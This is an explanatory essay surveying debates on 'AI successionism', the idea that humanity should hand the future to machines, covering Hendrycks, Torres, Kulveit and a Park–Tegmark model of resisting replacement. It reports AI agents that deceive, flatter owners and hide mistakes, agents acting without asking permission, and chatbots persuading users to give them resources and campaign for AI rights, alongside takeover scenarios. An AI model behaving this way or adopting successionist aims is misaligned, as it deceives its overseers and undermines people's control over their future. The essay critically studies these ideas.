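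An essay from Forethought, a research group, makes a more careful case for handing the future to AIs. It considers the objections that a handoff would take away people's say in their own future and that AIs might discover moral truths we would find alien. But it argues that a future built on something close to our present values would probably miss almost all possible value. Yudkowsky also thinks the best futures are easy to miss, but he sees that as a reason to keep human values.

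The essay is about whether to hand over to machines rather than when, though it warns that short-term efforts to prevent a handover could prevent it for good. This risk is the strongest reason for a successionist not to wait, because a century's delay loses very little if the handover still follows, but a great deal if people use that time to make it impossible.

### Hendrycks on selfish machines

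Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety doubts that competition will produce successors with good values, even if people want them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), he starts, like Moravec, from the idea that natural selection applies to machines too. Companies and armies are competing to replace people with AI agents, and an agent that gains power, or deceives when deception is useful, may do better than one that doesn't.

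*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for any trait that increases the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. A program that puts a thousand translators out of work is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a translator. So is an AI that helps engineers build a smarter model that people find harder to understand.

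The effect doesn't have to be strong. Suppose one kind of AI agent asks a person before doing anything risky, and another kind acts without asking. The hasty kind starts with 1 per cent of the market, but it is slightly cheaper to use, so the ratio of hasty agents to careful ones rises by 5 per cent a month. Half of all agents are hasty after 94 months, or a little under eight years, and 99 per cent are after another 94. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as customers prefer a slightly lower bill.

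People could select for kind agents, but only by judging the behaviour they notice. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which are mostly fond of us, and Moravec relied on something similar when he expected companies on Earth to compete for pensioners' money. Owners soon notice if a dog bites, but they may rate an agent highly when it flatters them and hides its mistakes, and selection then favours agents that are good at seeming kind.

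Hendrycks suggests giving AIs better motives, putting limits on what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Moravec's built-in laws and police clauses served much the same purpose. But Moravec expected selection to win in the end and advised us to be proud of the winners, while Hendrycks thinks we should keep trying to stop it.

This is also a problem for Sutton and Faggella, whose ideas conflict. Sutton wants AI to develop without central control, while Faggella wants a successor that is conscious and interested in new kinds of value. If Hendrycks is right, decentralised competition will select for whatever spreads best, which may meet neither of Faggella's conditions. Someone would therefore have to enforce them on every developer, and Sutton would call that control based on fear.

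### Torres on the word "extinction"

The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Truthdig, calls people like Moravec, Page and Sutton "pro-extinctionists". Torres compares them with two older groups, pessimists who think life contains too much suffering to continue and radical environmentalists who think the rest of nature would be better off without us. Most people in those groups want extinction to be voluntary. Torres finds the technologists more dangerous because their view is compatible with machines taking over by force, and because they have the money and skill to build the machines.

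Torres quotes Moravec introducing himself in 1989 as a writer who "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has less than a hundred years left, and who offers advice on speeding things up. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the author David A. Price describes today's successionists in similar terms, calling them the "cheerful apocalyptics".

The most original part of Torres's essay concerns the definition of human extinction, which most people take to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*. Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to change human nature, count our "posthuman" descendants as human too. On that definition, every ordinary person could die without humanity going extinct. Torres thinks this lets people campaign publicly against extinction while looking forward to what everyone else would call extinction. Musk, for example,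 has described a battle between "extinctionists" and "humanists". But his company Neuralink aims to merge brains with AI, and Torres thinks he and Page really disagree only about what should replace us.

Torres is right that the word is confusing, but "pro-extinctionist" is confusing too, because it covers very different futures. In one, everybody alive today lives as long as they like, and over ten thousand years their descendants choose so many improvements that biologists would no longer classify them as *Homo sapiens*. In another, machines kill all eight billion people in a single day. Our species disappears in both, but it would be strange to object to them equally. Torres partly allows for this by defining a humanist as someone who opposes our replacement within the next few centuries or millennia, which leaves room for slower change.

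The distinction matters for the philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres also discusses. Shiller argues that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. This goes further than Moravec, who hoped that many people would move into machines. Shiller's argument also assumes that there aren't enough resources for both them and us.

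### Why the idea spreads

In his essay, Kulveit focuses less on whether succession would be good than on why people come to believe it would. He argues that the belief relieves an uncomfortable conflict. People who build AI may know the argument that it could end badly for everyone, but they also want to be good people, to be on the winning side and to believe that technology makes life better. It is hard to reconcile these wishes with that argument and keep working.

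Culture then works like a search, in which people combine old ideas, repeat the ones that make them feel better and forget the rest. Kulveit lists the ideas available: humans don't amount to much ("dumb apes" is Faggella's phrase), defending them is like racism, history has already decided, power is admirable for its own sake, and the machines are our children (he quotes Moravec on "mind children"). Combining several of these can reassure a worried engineer that the work is heroic and the future will be fine.

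Forum commenters on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that explaining a belief by its emotional appeal can discredit nearly anything. A critic could equally say that people worry about AI risk because they enjoy knowing a terrible secret, and neither explanation shows that the belief is false. Kulveit replied that he had chosen succession because it needs a special explanation. He argued that it doesn't help people predict anything or solve practical problems, and that almost no philosophers support it. He doubted that many people reach it by careful reasoning.

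Moravec fits the theory in some ways, since he was a builder who expected intelligent machines soon, and reviewers had called his ideas a nightmare. But he was obsessed with robots from childhood, and by 1978 he was already welcoming machines as heirs, well before most of his colleagues saw any danger he might need to explain away. He may have liked robots first and found the arguments later. If that is common, successionists would cluster in AI companies because the field attracts them, not because people change their minds to feel better about their jobs. A survey of people's views before they enter the field and again some years later could tell the two explanations apart.

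Kulveit also gives direct arguments in an appendix that don't depend on the psychology. The best one grants that humanity might someday choose to hand over the future, after people have become much better at thinking, both individually and together. That would be quite different from a handover that happens because nobody managed to stop it, which is the kind Moravec forecast. Kulveit argues that successionists often defend the first kind and then treat the defence as if it covered the second.

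He also warns against trusting a machine that argues well for its own promotion. Some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A system can become more persuasive without getting better at moral philosophy, so when a future one convinces us that it deserves to inherit the world, its success may not be evidence that it does.

### Can belief make succession inevitable?

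Moravec, Sutton and Verdon all treat machine succession almost as a law of nature. Six years after *Life 3.0*, Tegmark and the researcher Peter Park modelled what happens when people believe this. They imagine a struggle between a movement that wants AI limited to assisting people and one that wants no such limit.

Each side is split into parts, which fight one battle at a time. The human side has m parts and the replacement side has n. If the replacement side is s times as strong overall, the human side's chance of eventually winning is

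q = (1 − (sm/n)ᵐ) / (1 − (sm/n)ᵐ⁺ⁿ),

except when sm = n, where it is m/(m + n).

Suppose the replacement side is four times as strong but split into ten parts. A united human side can bring its full strength against one part at a time, and its chance of winning is 60 per cent. That chance falls to 39 per cent if the human side splits in two, and to about one in a thousand if it splits into five.

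Unity costs something, though. An illustrator who is losing work today needs help from an accountant who may not lose any for ten years. Let c be what it costs each member to unite, b the yearly benefit of winning and r the rate at which people discount the future. In Park and Tegmark's model, uniting is worthwhile for a member if

c < (q₁ − q₀) × b / (eʳ − 1),

where q₁ is the chance of winning together and q₀ the chance of winning divided. Someone who thinks the machines will win either way puts both chances at zero. The right-hand side is then zero too, so that person won't pay anything to help, however much they would hate to lose.

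Predicting that succession is inevitable can therefore help bring it about. People have reason to ask for better evidence before they believe the prediction, but it could still be true. The result depends heavily on s, and Park and Tegmark's formula can't be used to determine how large s is. If the replacement side were twenty times as strong instead of four, even a fully united human side would have only about one chance in 2,000.
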